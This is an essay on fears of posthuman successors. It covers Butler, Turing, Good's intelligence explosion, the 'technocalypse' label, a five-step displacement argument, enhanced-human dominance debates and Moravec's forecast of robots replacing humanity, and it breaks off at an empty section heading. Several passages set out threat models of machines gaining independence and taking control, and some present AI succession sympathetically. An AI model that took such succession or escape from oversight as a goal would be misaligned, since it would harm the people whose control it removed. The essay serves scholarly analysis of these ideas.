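# Fear of posthuman successors and the "technocalypse" narrative

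## The fear of being replaced: terms, origins and the argument in five steps

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes his definition: "man remaining man, but transcending himself". *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022), an entry in an encyclopedia of anthropology, traces the organised movement to California in the 1980s, among people interested in space travel, computing and freezing the dead for later revival. The movement's first representative body, the World Transhumanist Association, was founded in 1998.

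Transhumanists hope for longer lives and better minds, but that hope has always come with the worry that technology could produce something better than humans, which might then rule or replace them. Farman finds a tension on this point in Huxley's essay. Huxley's phrase has man remaining man, which seems to rule this out, but the essay also casts humans as agents of a destiny larger than themselves, the universe's growing awareness of itself. Later transhumanists concluded that humanity might one day yield that role to superior machines.

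### Posthumans, superintelligence and the singularity

A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities far exceed any present human's. The narrower term "superintelligence" means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. A person who lived for a thousand years with ordinary intelligence might count as posthuman but would not be superintelligent.

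The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer foresee or steer events. The word was once used more loosely, without reference to self-improving machines. Bostrom quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". According to Bostrom, transhumanists disagree about the modern version, and some think such a sudden break will probably never happen.

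A successor is any posthuman or machine that takes over the place humans now hold, whether or not humans survive. It could be a human changed by genetic changes, drugs or implants, or a machine that was never human. Farman reports a similar division among scholars, between "carbon-based" and "silicon-based" transhumanism. Changed humans would start out as somebody's children or neighbours, and people who fear them mostly fear a split within humanity. A machine has no family ties, and any concern it has for humans must come from how people build and train it. Uploading means copying the working of a brain into a computer in the hope that the person continues there. Whether an upload is a changed human or a machine with a human's memories depends on what one thinks a person is.

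### Butler, Turing and Good

Stories about creations that escape their makers are very old. Bostrom mentions the golem of Jewish legend, which a holy man brings to life from inanimate matter, and the broomstick that the sorcerer's apprentice sets to fetch water and cannot stop. Both creations are dangerous because nobody controls them, but neither is a candidate to replace humanity, and the golem cannot even speak. The idea that humans might have a successor depended on Charles Darwin's work. Bostrom writes that after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, people could more plausibly see present-day humanity as an early phase of evolution than as its endpoint.

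Four years later, Samuel Butler applied the idea to engines in *Darwin among the Machines*. Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, wrote it as a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". He treats machinery as a new kingdom of life that follows the vegetable and animal kingdoms, as they followed the mineral. He traces its ancestry to the lever and names the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, as its most impressive living specimen. He argues that usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, because people keep and improve the designs that serve them and let the others die out, as watches may one day drive out clocks. Engineers also keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expects to do for them what intellect has done for humans. "We are ourselves creating our own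 successors," he writes, and he predicts that in the course of ages humans will find themselves the inferior race.

Butler then gives two incompatible verdicts on this. In the first, cheerful one, man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably live better as a domestic animal than he does wild. The machines will treat him kindly because they need him to feed them, repair them and, above all, build their offspring. Butler recognizes that this dependence, and the kindness with it, might end if machines ever acquired reproductive organs of their own, which human inventors would gladly give them. The second verdict is a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler says that if readers answer that this is impossible, they have proved that the servitude has already begun.

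In his letter, Butler imagines machines gaining ground without ever revolting, because each day more people spend their lives tending them, and each of those people has a reason to do so. The letter's jokes, which include steam engines courting, make it hard to know how seriously to take him, but this reasoning does not depend on them.

Butler developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery out of this fear. He writes there that we must choose between much present suffering and seeing ourselves "gradually superseded by our own creatures". He is less reassuring than in the letter, saying that the machines will rule "with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us".

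Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, had Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in mind when he discussed thinking machines on BBC radio. Most of Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, is about how to build such a machine. Turing proposes starting with something simple and educating it. A schoolmaster would hold two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and the machine would keep indexes of its past choices and their results. He considers what would follow from success only in the last paragraph. He thinks machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. He concludes that "at some stage therefore" we should expect them to take control in the way Butler described.

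That "therefore" depends on assumptions Turing does not defend. He gives reasons to expect machines to have superior ability, but none to expect that they would want control or that ability alone would be enough to gain it. His two keys are a method for giving a machine preferences, but he does not return to them when he discusses the takeover.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing separates losing control of machines from being humbled by them, two things that his other lecture of that year runs together. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he says we should as a species "feel greatly humbled". He compares this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which troubles nobody because it looks millions of years off. He thinks the machine danger is closer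 and, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come within the next millennium. Turing uses these points to explain why so many people resist the idea of thinking machines for what he calls irrational reasons, not as evidence that machines cannot think. He grants, though, that the prospect "can give us anxiety".

Neither Butler nor Turing explained why machines should pull far ahead of humans. The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, had outlined a reason by the end of the 1950s. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) says that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He writes that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing will be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

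The famous version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

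Humans would therefore never need to invent anything else, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument and notes that people now often use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion itself. He also explains why the process should repeat. The first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any human, so it can design a machine better than any that humans can design. Humans designed the first machine, so the new one is better than the first. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after it.

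This gives a rising sequence, but not necessarily an explosion. If the first improvement adds one unit of intelligence and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, the machines get better forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. For an explosion, the improvements must stay large and come quickly, and each machine must actually build the next. Good's argument does not establish any of this. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a passage in which Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The missed date does not refute his reasoning, but it is a warning that his reasoning gives little indication of speed.

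Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out both this sentence and the condition that the machine be docile. Barrat reads Good as believing that problems such as war and the nuclear arms race had become too hard for humans to solve, so the machine that might save humanity also endangered it. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant of many years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

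### The word "technocalypse"

The popular label, "technocalypse", has much less history behind it. Its best documented use is as the title of *TechnoCalyps*, a three-part Belgian documentary written and directed by Frank Theys and released in 2006. Theys presents genetics, robotics, artificial intelligence, bionics and nanotechnology as converging on the single goal of taking humanity beyond its limits, and he examines the scientific, ethical and metaphysical sides of that project.

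Theys questioned people with very different views. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Max More, who are all hopeful about a posthuman future, appear in the film. So do Kirkpatrick Sale and David Noble, two critics of technology, and Theodore Kaczynski, who killed people with mail bombs in the name of opposing it. Theys also interviewed the theologian Anne Foerst and Rael, the founder of a religion centred on extraterrestrials. One reviewer took the film's subject to be the quest for immortality, although the title suggests catastrophe. It is unclear whether Theys coined the word "technocalypse".

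Commentators have since used the term more loosely. joebot.xyz's *Countdown to Gigadeath*, an essay hostile to transhumanism, calls the researcher Hugo de Garis "the mad prophet of the technocalypse". De Garis, another of Theys's interviewees, expects people to build "artilects", artificial intellects of godlike power. In the essay, the label covers two different disasters. The artilects might exterminate humanity, or humans might kill one another by the billion in a war over whether to build them. This war could break out even if no artilect existed, because a widespread belief that one was coming would be enough to cause it.

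The word "technocalypse" has no settled scholarly definition. The nearest academic term is "technological millenarianism". CenSAMM's *Technological Millenarianism*, a profile from a research centre on apocalyptic movements, applies it to beliefs that technology will bring "a new golden age or alternatively the destruction of the human race". The academic term suits Theys's film rather well because it covers both the hope and the dread. But it only classifies believers, and to judge whether they are right, we have to set out their beliefs as an argument.

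### The displacement argument

The fear that Butler, Turing and Good each touched on can be put in five steps. Call it the displacement argument.

1. **Creation.** Humans create beings of a new kind, or turn some of themselves into such beings.
2. **Superiority.** These beings surpass ordinary humans in the abilities that decide who gets their way.
3. **Independence.** What they aim at does not depend on what humans want.
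4. **Dominance.** So they come to control the world that humans used to control.
5. **Loss.** This is a bad outcome.

The argument as stated is missing two premises. The "so" in Dominance assumes that superior beings with aims of their own will take control, but they might leave humans alone, or fail because they lack allies or electricity. Getting from Dominance to Loss also requires a value judgement, for instance that human self-rule matters whatever replaces it. With both premises added, the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all the premises must accept the conclusion.

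The argument is also fragile, since its conclusion no longer follows if any one step fails. Without Superiority, humans keep the advantage. Without Independence, the new beings are extremely able helpers, which is what Good hoped for. Without Dominance, humans and the new beings live side by side.

Doubts about the steps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the first four steps an 80% chance, assuming that the steps before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Assuming the earlier steps matters because Independence may seem unlikely on its own but much more likely if Superiority holds, since a mind far beyond ours could be hard to keep to our purposes. Anyone who estimates each step separately and then multiplies the results may get a figure that is much too low.

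The early authors emphasize different steps. Good argues at length for Superiority and treats Independence as something designers can prevent. Turing goes from Superiority to Dominance and says nothing about Independence. Later writers on AI risk try to supply the missing argument by claiming that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. If the successors are enhanced humans, different steps become doubtful. They may well share our aims, and if everyone who wants the enhancement can have it, there may be few unenhanced people left to dominate.

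One can also accept the first four steps and reject Loss. Butler comes close when he says that domesticated humans would be better off. Some recent writers reject it fully, holding that handing the future to sufficiently worthy AI would be good even if humans died out, a view known as AI successionism. De Garis, by contrast, calls the extermination of humanity a total tragedy in the passages that joebot.xyz quotes, but still wants at least part of humanity to build the artilects. He therefore accepts Loss but thinks that something else outweighs it.

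### Death, subjection and unimportance

People disagree over Loss partly because they have different losses in mind. Some fear death. In *R.U.R.*, the Czech play of the early 1920s that introduced the word "robot", robots destroy the humans who made them. Others fear subjection, as in Butler, where humans are alive and well fed but owned by machines. Still others fear becoming unimportant. Turing's humbled species can still switch the machines off, so it is neither dead nor ruled, but it is no longer the most intelligent.

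Each of these can happen without the others, so a reassurance about one may not address the rest. If machines need people to maintain them, they have a reason to keep people alive, but they could still keep them in subjection, as a farmer keeps cattle. A reliable off switch would prevent subjection, and probably extermination too, but it would not make anyone feel less outclassed. Unimportance is the hardest of the three to prevent by engineering, because it follows as soon as Superiority holds, whatever the new beings want and whoever is in charge. It is also the most open to the reply that nothing has been lost, since most people already live among others who are cleverer and do not think their own lives worth less for it.

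## The case that enhanced humans would dominate everyone else

Several writers argue that enhanced humans, despite having human families, would end up killing, enslaving or outranking everyone else. Not all of these writers assume that enhanced humans would be wicked.

### Two human species and a treaty against them

*Protecting the Endangered Human*, written by three legal scholars five years after the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, makes the most violent prediction (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002). It predicts that once doctors could copy a person, people would want better children, and scientists would start altering the genes in the cell nucleus before using it for cloning. If that worked, a new species or subspecies would emerge. Its members would probably regard the old humans as inferior, even as savages, and "fit for slavery or slaughter". The old humans might see the danger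 and kill the posthumans first.

The idea of a split into two groups comes from Lee Silver, a biologist who expected parents to buy genetic advantages for their children much as they now pay for early schooling, eventually dividing people into the enhanced "GenRich" and the unenhanced "naturals". Silver thought the market made this unstoppable, but Annas and colleagues think law could stop it. They give little weight to the hope that everyone might get the enhancements, because fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to modern medical care when they wrote.

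The prediction that enhanced humans would dominate everyone else rests on two motives, contempt and fear. Contempt leads to violence only if the enhanced think badly of ordinary people and act on it, but fear could lead to violence even without contempt. If ordinary people expected to be enslaved, they might attack posthumans who had no such plans, and posthumans who foresaw the attack would have a reason to strike first.

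Annas and colleagues offer little evidence for any of this. They cite Silver and a series of novels by Nancy Kress, and they call the potential for genocide "predictable" without saying how likely it is. History shows that people enslave and exterminate one another, but the perpetrators and victims belonged to the same species and had much the same abilities. Atrocity therefore does not require a real biological difference, and it is hard to know how much one would add to the risk.

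Annas and colleagues drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species to prevent the split. Countries that joined would have to take all reasonable steps, including criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one carrying intentional inheritable changes. They would also have to regulate fertility clinics, and could not opt out of particular articles. Annas and colleagues hold that human rights depend on membership of the human species, so changing the species threatens the foundation of those rights. In their view, no scientist or company may make that decision alone, and it belongs to a body that represents everyone on Earth. They want the ban first, so that anyone who wants to proceed must make the case for changing the law.

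Annas and colleagues also say that the danger to the children would justify the treaty by itself, so one can support it without believing the prediction. Someone who does believe the prediction might find the treaty too narrow, because it covers pregnancies and would not apply to an adult who became far more intelligent through drugs or implants.

The United Nations was already discussing a narrower treaty, a French and German proposal to ban human cloning. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks for about two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). National laws went further. According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), which opposes editing genes that children inherit, more than 50 countries have rules that require restraint,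 and 29 of them have ratified a binding treaty, the Oviedo Convention. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes, in breach of non-binding Chinese guidelines. Annas and colleagues had wanted a single international ban because researchers can move to another country. He Jiankui was trying to make the babies resistant to HIV, however, which is a long way from creating a new species.

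### Fukuyama's argument from equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears a loss that could happen without violence. He set out the argument in his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), and then more briefly in an essay for *Foreign Policy*. According to Bostrom's reply, the magazine had asked eight intellectuals which idea would most threaten human welfare if people embraced it.

In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) argues that the first victim of transhumanism might be equality. People differ in looks, strength and intelligence, yet liberal democracies give them the same rights. Fukuyama thinks this depends on a belief that all humans share an essence that matters far more than those differences. The belief spread slowly, and the Americans who declared all men equal in 1776 did not include women or black people. Transhumanists now propose to modify that essence. If some people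 do so, Fukuyama asks, "what rights will these enhanced creatures claim", and what rights will they have compared with the people they leave behind?

Fukuyama expects people to accept one attractive treatment after another rather than convert suddenly to transhumanism. Once some have moved ahead, others may feel that they have to follow. Most people in the poorest countries will not have that choice. He also doubts that anyone could improve one trait without changing others. In his view, people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and people without aggression could not defend themselves. If he is right, parents who wanted only a cleverer child might also get one with different loyalties, which makes it less safe to assume that enhanced people would share our aims.

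In the book, Fukuyama calls the human essence "Factor X". According to *All Too Human*, an unfriendly review in In These Times, he treats it as an emergent property of the human genome, one that the genes produce together and no single gene contains. This makes it very hard to say which genetic change would destroy it. He Jiankui's edit presumably would not, and Fukuyama gives no test for more ambitious edits.

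If rights come from the human essence, people who had lost it would have a weaker claim to rights than everyone else, so Factor X cannot justify extra rights for the enhanced. In their draft treaty, Annas and colleagues express concern that people with altered genes might suffer unequal treatment. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, likewise argues that radical enhancement could lower a person's moral status. Fukuyama's fear makes more sense as a prediction about what enhanced people would believe. If they were plainly more able than their neighbours, they might stop believing that a common humanity matters more than ability. If they also held most of the power, everyone else's rights would depend on whether they kept that belief.

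How likely this is depends partly on who gets the technology. The review in *In These Times* points out that Fukuyama expects drugs to deliver most of these changes sooner than genetic engineering will. Cheap pills could spread the advantages widely, yet he forecasts civil war between genetic haves and have-nots.

### Could enhanced people rank above us morally?

Fukuyama assumes that enhanced humans would be wrong to claim higher rights. Agar (2012) argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that their claim might be correct.

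A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Its moral status is how much it counts compared with other beings. A cat and a person both have standing, but most people think the person counts for more and would rescue the person first from a burning building. Agar calls beings whose status would be higher than ours "post-persons", and calls us "mere persons". The dispute is about the mental abilities that make a being a person. Other abilities could be radically enhanced without making someone a post-person. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper from 2023, gives the example of an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles an hour, which would give nobody a reason to rank the runner above other people.

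Agar is arguing against the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who holds in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that personhood is a threshold. On the account he favours, persons are beings who can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. Once a being can do this, doing it better makes no moral difference. Similarly, a superb driver has no more right to use the road than someone who barely passed the driving test. Buchanan finds the idea of a higher threshold unconvincing because nobody has described one, though he does not claim to have proved it impossible.

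Agar replies that there may be further thresholds above the one humans have crossed. A language school may sort its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences within the intermediate class do not matter, but a student who improves enough moves up. Moral status could work the same way, with all present humans in one class. That would explain why the cleverest human has no higher status than an ordinary one, while still allowing for beings with a higher status than humans.

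He also offers an explanation for why nobody can describe the class above persons. If belonging to that class requires a kind of reasoning, fully understanding that reasoning would mean being able to do it, at least haltingly. Someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of arithmetic, can reproduce the main steps of the proof, not just state its conclusion. By the same logic, anyone who fully understood what set post-persons apart would already be one.

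This shows at most that higher statuses could exist without our being able to describe them. To argue that they probably do exist, Agar points to the statuses we already know:

- rocks, which have zero status;
- animals that can feel, such as sheep and toads;
- persons.

Practical reasoning seems to have no upper limit, so there is an enormous range of possible minds above ours. We know of three moral statuses in the range we have observed, and Agar thinks it unlikely that there are no others beyond it. He compares this inference to the search for intelligent life elsewhere, which extrapolates from only one inhabited planet.

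Three cases are only a few more than one, and the rock adds little because having zero status seems much like not counting at all. The comparison is also weak because each step up adds a new capacity. Animals differ from rocks because they can feel, and on Buchanan's account, persons differ from other animals because they can answer for what they do. Agar's post-persons, however, may only have much more of a capacity that we already have.

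The main disagreement is over whether a great deal more could be enough. The philosopher David DeGrazia, who also thinks that post-persons are possible, has argued that accountability comes in degrees. A well-trained dog is answerable for a few things, such as coming when called, but we give it a lower status because it falls so far short of us. Beings who hardly ever made a moral mistake could say the same of humans. Buchanan answers that dogs are not accountable at all. In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), a reply to his critics, DeGrazia grants that Buchanan makes a decent case. If Buchanan is right about dogs, they differ from people in kind, and the comparison doesn't support a further rank above people.

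### Sacrifice without wrongdoing

If post-persons did have a higher status, Agar thinks we would have a great deal to fear, even though he assumes they would respect everyone's moral claims and treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve.

Most people accept that an extreme emergency can justify sacrificing someone. Agar borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a few workers at a nuclear power plant must die to stop the reactor from destroying a town. If post-persons existed, ordinary people would be the better candidates for such a sacrifice. Such emergencies are rare, so that alone might not harm us much. Agar worries more about what he calls "supreme opportunities", where a sacrifice would bring a large benefit instead of preventing a disaster.

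Nobody may kill a person in a medical experiment, even to make a valuable discovery. Agar sees two possible reasons. Persons may be protected because they can reason about what to do, which would still be true if post-persons existed, or because they have the highest status of anyone involved, which would not. He favours the second explanation because of how people treat beings below them. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. He adds that abler minds would find uses for us that we cannot foresee, as humans have found uses for things that apes ignore.

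These examples support Agar only if our treatment of monkeys is justified. Someone who thinks the experiments are wrong can say that people abuse their position and that post-persons would abuse theirs. The philosopher Thomas Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar answers that each status covers a wide range of abilities, so the difference in treatment between one status and the next is likely to be large, as it is between animals and us.

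He concludes that we should avoid any degree of cognitive enhancement that risks creating post-persons. Nobody has a duty to create them, but once they existed, their needs would rightly come before ours. An ordinary person they sacrificed would have a complaint only against whoever created the post-persons. This is an unusual form of the displacement argument because ordinary people lose out even though the new beings do nothing wrong.

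### One dose of medicine

A hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who will die without it. Maria is an ordinary person and has waited longer. Theo is so enhanced that he may be a post-person.

If Buchanan is right, Maria and Theo are both persons and have equal status. The hospital must choose between them on grounds it could use for two ordinary patients, such as time on the waiting list, the chance of recovery, or a lottery. If it goes by waiting time, Maria gets the drug. But equal status does not guarantee her an equal chance. If the hospital favours whoever would gain more years of life, and the drug would give Maria 40 years and Theo 400, Theo gets it, much as a patient of 20 might come before one of 80 today.

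If Agar is right, Theo would get the drug before Maria even if both would gain the same number of years. Agar compares this to the use of monkeys in research on Parkinson's disease. People would object vigorously if a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for the resulting treatment, even though monkeys had suffered to produce it. Maria would get the drug only when no post-person needed it, so her best hope would be that it became plentiful.

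The two views differ even more if developing the drug for Theo would require a lethal experiment on Maria. Buchanan's view rules this out because she is a person. On Agar's view it may be permissible, and Maria would be a very good subject because post-persons would be descended from people like her.

### Law, a continuum and shared citizenship

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) separates two fears that critics of enhancement often conflate. The first is that becoming posthuman would degrade those who do it, and the second is that posthumans would threaten everyone else.

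The bioethicist Leon Kass voices the first fear, predicting that complete technical control of human nature would leave people feeble and contented, like the characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that those characters are not posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds. He also thinks people are right to refuse some of nature's gifts, such as cancer and dementia. Even if Kass were correct, the harm would fall on those who chose to change, and Bostrom would try education and persuasion before any ban.

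On the second fear, Bostrom quotes the prediction by Annas and colleagues and replies that every society already contains groups that could kill or enslave others. The tallest 90% of the population could band together against the shortest 10%, but they do not, because laws and institutions restrain the strong even where citizens differ widely in strength and intelligence. He also doubts that humanity would divide into two species. He expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with people who have none, so there would be no clear division between two opposing sides.

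The comparison with height is only partly reassuring. Tall people have no common interest that sets them against short people, and being tall gives them no control over courts or armies. Law restrains a strong person because the police and courts, backed by most of the public, are stronger. It has done much less for people it excluded, such as enslaved people in the United States, where a working legal system enforced slavery.

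A continuum of enhancement would also have to last. If nearly everyone who bought a small enhancement later bought a larger one, few people would remain in the middle of the range, leaving two groups. A continuum does not answer Agar's argument either, because the students in his language school also range continuously from beginners to fluent speakers, and the school still divides them into classes.

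Bostrom replies to Fukuyama that one group can gain dignity without another losing it. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who were not white, without having to reduce anyone else's. He sees no reason why they could not extend it to posthumans too. The precedent is encouraging, but in each of those cases the group seeking equality had less power than the group granting it. Enhanced people might already hold more power than ordinary people, who would then have to ask them for equality.

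James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, turns this hope into a political proposal in *Humanism for Personhood* (2004). He thinks rights and citizenship should belong to persons, whatever their species, and calls the opposite view "human-racism". Great apes and whales would have some claim to rough moral parity with humans because of their mental complexity. Enhanced and unenhanced people would all be persons, so they could be citizens of the same state under the same laws. This answers Fukuyama's objection, because equality would no longer depend on a shared human essence that enhancement might damage.

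However, Hughes needs Buchanan's threshold. If apes deserve a moral status close to ours because of their mental complexity, Agar can ask why posthumans' much greater complexity should not give them a higher status than ours. Hughes can answer only that personhood is enough for full status and that nothing beyond it counts.

### When the gap is very large

Equal moral status would still not guarantee equal citizenship. Douglas describes the difficulty in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015). Adults generally think they are entitled to run political institutions that exclude children and that some people with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. Greatly enhanced people might be capable of forms of cooperation far beyond ours. By the same reasoning, they might seem entitled to build political institutions too complicated for us and run society through them.

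Children have the same moral status as adults, and nobody may experiment on them as people do on monkeys, but they cannot vote. Buchanan's threshold could leave ordinary humans in a similar position, protected from slaughter but with no say in political decisions. Most children eventually get the vote, but ordinary adults would have no such prospect unless they accepted enhancement. If they were willing, enhanced people could keep simpler institutions for everyone's sake or explain their decisions in terms we could follow.

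Bostrom's appeal to law has a similar limit. If a few enhanced people could defeat every police force and army, ordinary humans could not enforce any law against them. Other enhanced people might do so on ordinary humans' behalf, as humans now enforce laws that protect animals from other humans. Those laws prevent a good deal of cruelty but still allow people to eat the animals. Unlike animals, ordinary humans could argue their case and point out broken promises, but that would help only if the enhanced cared about answering them.

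Bostrom stops relying on law when the gap is this large. He considers someone who wants to create, or become, a being that could take over the planet, a case he calls science fiction for the time being. He says the creator would have to make sure that the being was free of psychopathic tendencies and had "humane inclinations". His answer to the displacement argument is now that the strong must care about us before they have the chance to gain control, rather than that they would fail to gain it.

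That duty fits a single project with someone in charge. Fukuyama expects people to accept enhancements gradually, which could produce an equally large gap over several generations. Each set of parents would have made their child only slightly more capable than their neighbors' children, without deciding to create a being that could take over the planet.

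## The case that machines would replace us, as transhumanists first made it

Genetic enhancement would open a gap between people slowly, because each step has to wait for children to grow up, whereas engineers can revise a machine in months. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based a detailed forecast of human replacement on this difference in speed, and he looked forward to that replacement.

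### Moravec's robot heirs

Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), calls learning a faster kind of evolution because a brain can change its own connections within one lifetime, while genes improve over many. Culture is faster still, because people can pass on what they have learned. In *Mind Children*, Moravec concludes that robots able to design their own successors could carry culture forward without human bodies, which would leave our DNA "out of a job". He thinks humans have been part machine since the first stone tools. DeLashmutt's theological critique, *Immanence for Transcendence*, quotes his description of present-day people as "uncomfortable half-breeds".

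Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, gave a timetable for the forecast. He compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching it would take a billion calculations a second. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected machines to catch up in less than fifty. He predicted robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, and robots that reason like humans between 2030 and 2040. The paper also appeared in the 1994 proceedings of the first conference of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, edited by Max More, so transhumanists were discussing the replacement of humans by machines early in the movement's history.

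### A worker who costs more than a machine

Moravec's next book, *Robot* (1999), contains his bleakest version of the argument, which Joy quotes at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thinks robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and push the prices beyond what humans could afford.

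Suppose Ana packs 100 boxes a day in a warehouse and needs $40 a day for food, rent and heating. A new robot packs the same number of boxes for $10 a day. The warehouse will now pay Ana $10 at most, which leaves her $30 short, and changing jobs will not help if robots can do every other job as cheaply.

Now suppose demand from the robot industries doubles the price of energy, land and materials. The robot now costs $20 a day, so Ana can ask for $20. Her upkeep has risen to $80, which leaves her $60 short. As long as she needs four times as much of these resources as the robot to do the same work, no general rise or fall in resource prices will give her a wage she can live on.

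Economists have a standard reply to the idea that an abler rival puts everyone else out of work. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, published in 1817 to explain trade between countries, implies that even someone who is worse at everything can have something worth selling. Suppose, at the original prices, that the robot can either pack 100 boxes in a day or make 50 repairs that sell for $2 each, and that Ana is hopeless at repairs. If robots are scarce, each day that one spends packing costs its owner $100 in lost repairs. The owner would do better to have Ana pack the boxes and could pay her up to $100 for every 100 she packs, so the robot's skill at repairs has raised her wage.

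This depends on robots being scarce. If the owner can get a second robot for $10 a day, he will use it for the boxes, and Ana's pay falls back to $10. Comparative advantage means that somebody can gain by hiring her, but the pay may be too low to live on. The principle protects workers while robots are scarce, or while some jobs still need a human. Moravec's forecast is about a later time, when factories can turn out robots that do everything.

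### Who would own the robots?

People would not need wages if they owned part of the robots, a possibility Moravec considered in *The Age of Robots*. He starts with an economy in which robots run the farms and factories while people sell services to one another. The robots buy none of those services, so money flows to industry and does not come back, until warehouses fill with goods that nobody can afford. But shareholders would still receive dividends, which they could spend.

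If only a few people held shares, everyone else would depend on serving them, much as townspeople once depended on landowners. Moravec expects the majority to vote against this. They could instead give every citizen stock in trusts that own the automated industries, an idea he credits to James Albus, who led automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards. Or they could tax robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Moravec makes the same exception in the passage quoted from *Robot*, where he says governments could support people "in high style" on the robots' output, "perhaps for a long while".

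This makes Ana's living depend on voters keeping control of the robot companies. Moravec would write company law into the companies' own software and require the companies to act together against any that went rogue. In a 1995 interview, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt objected that the second rule existed only to repair failures of the first, and that the system looked unstable. Platt's *Superhumanism* reports that Moravec replied, "It is unstable," and added that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

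In his essay, Moravec expects companies competing for customers to become so good at human psychology that they steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". This is a further difficulty for his argument, because those customers are also the voters who are supposed to keep the companies in check.

Moravec does not expect the arrangement to last. People who wanted to become robots, or to enhance themselves beyond broad human limits, would have to give up their vote and legal standing as humans and leave Earth. Companies would move dangerous research to the asteroids, where taxes and rules are lighter. If a parent company failed, its space division would continue unsupervised and begin to redesign itself. Moravec calls both the emigrants and these unsupervised divisions "Exes". They would compete for material and energy, and would eventually want Earth's. "I don't think humanity will last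 long under these conditions," he told Platt, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

None of this troubled Moravec. He told Platt that the robots would be a continuation of us and would no more make us extinct than our children do. He also expected them to take an interest in their ancestors, and perhaps to re-create us in simulations. The comparison with children is weak because parents die of old age whether or not they have children, while Moravec's robots would take resources from people who could otherwise have gone on living. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, see the influence of older apocalyptic belief in Moravec's prediction of an earthly paradise followed by the end of biological life.

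### Vinge's two routes

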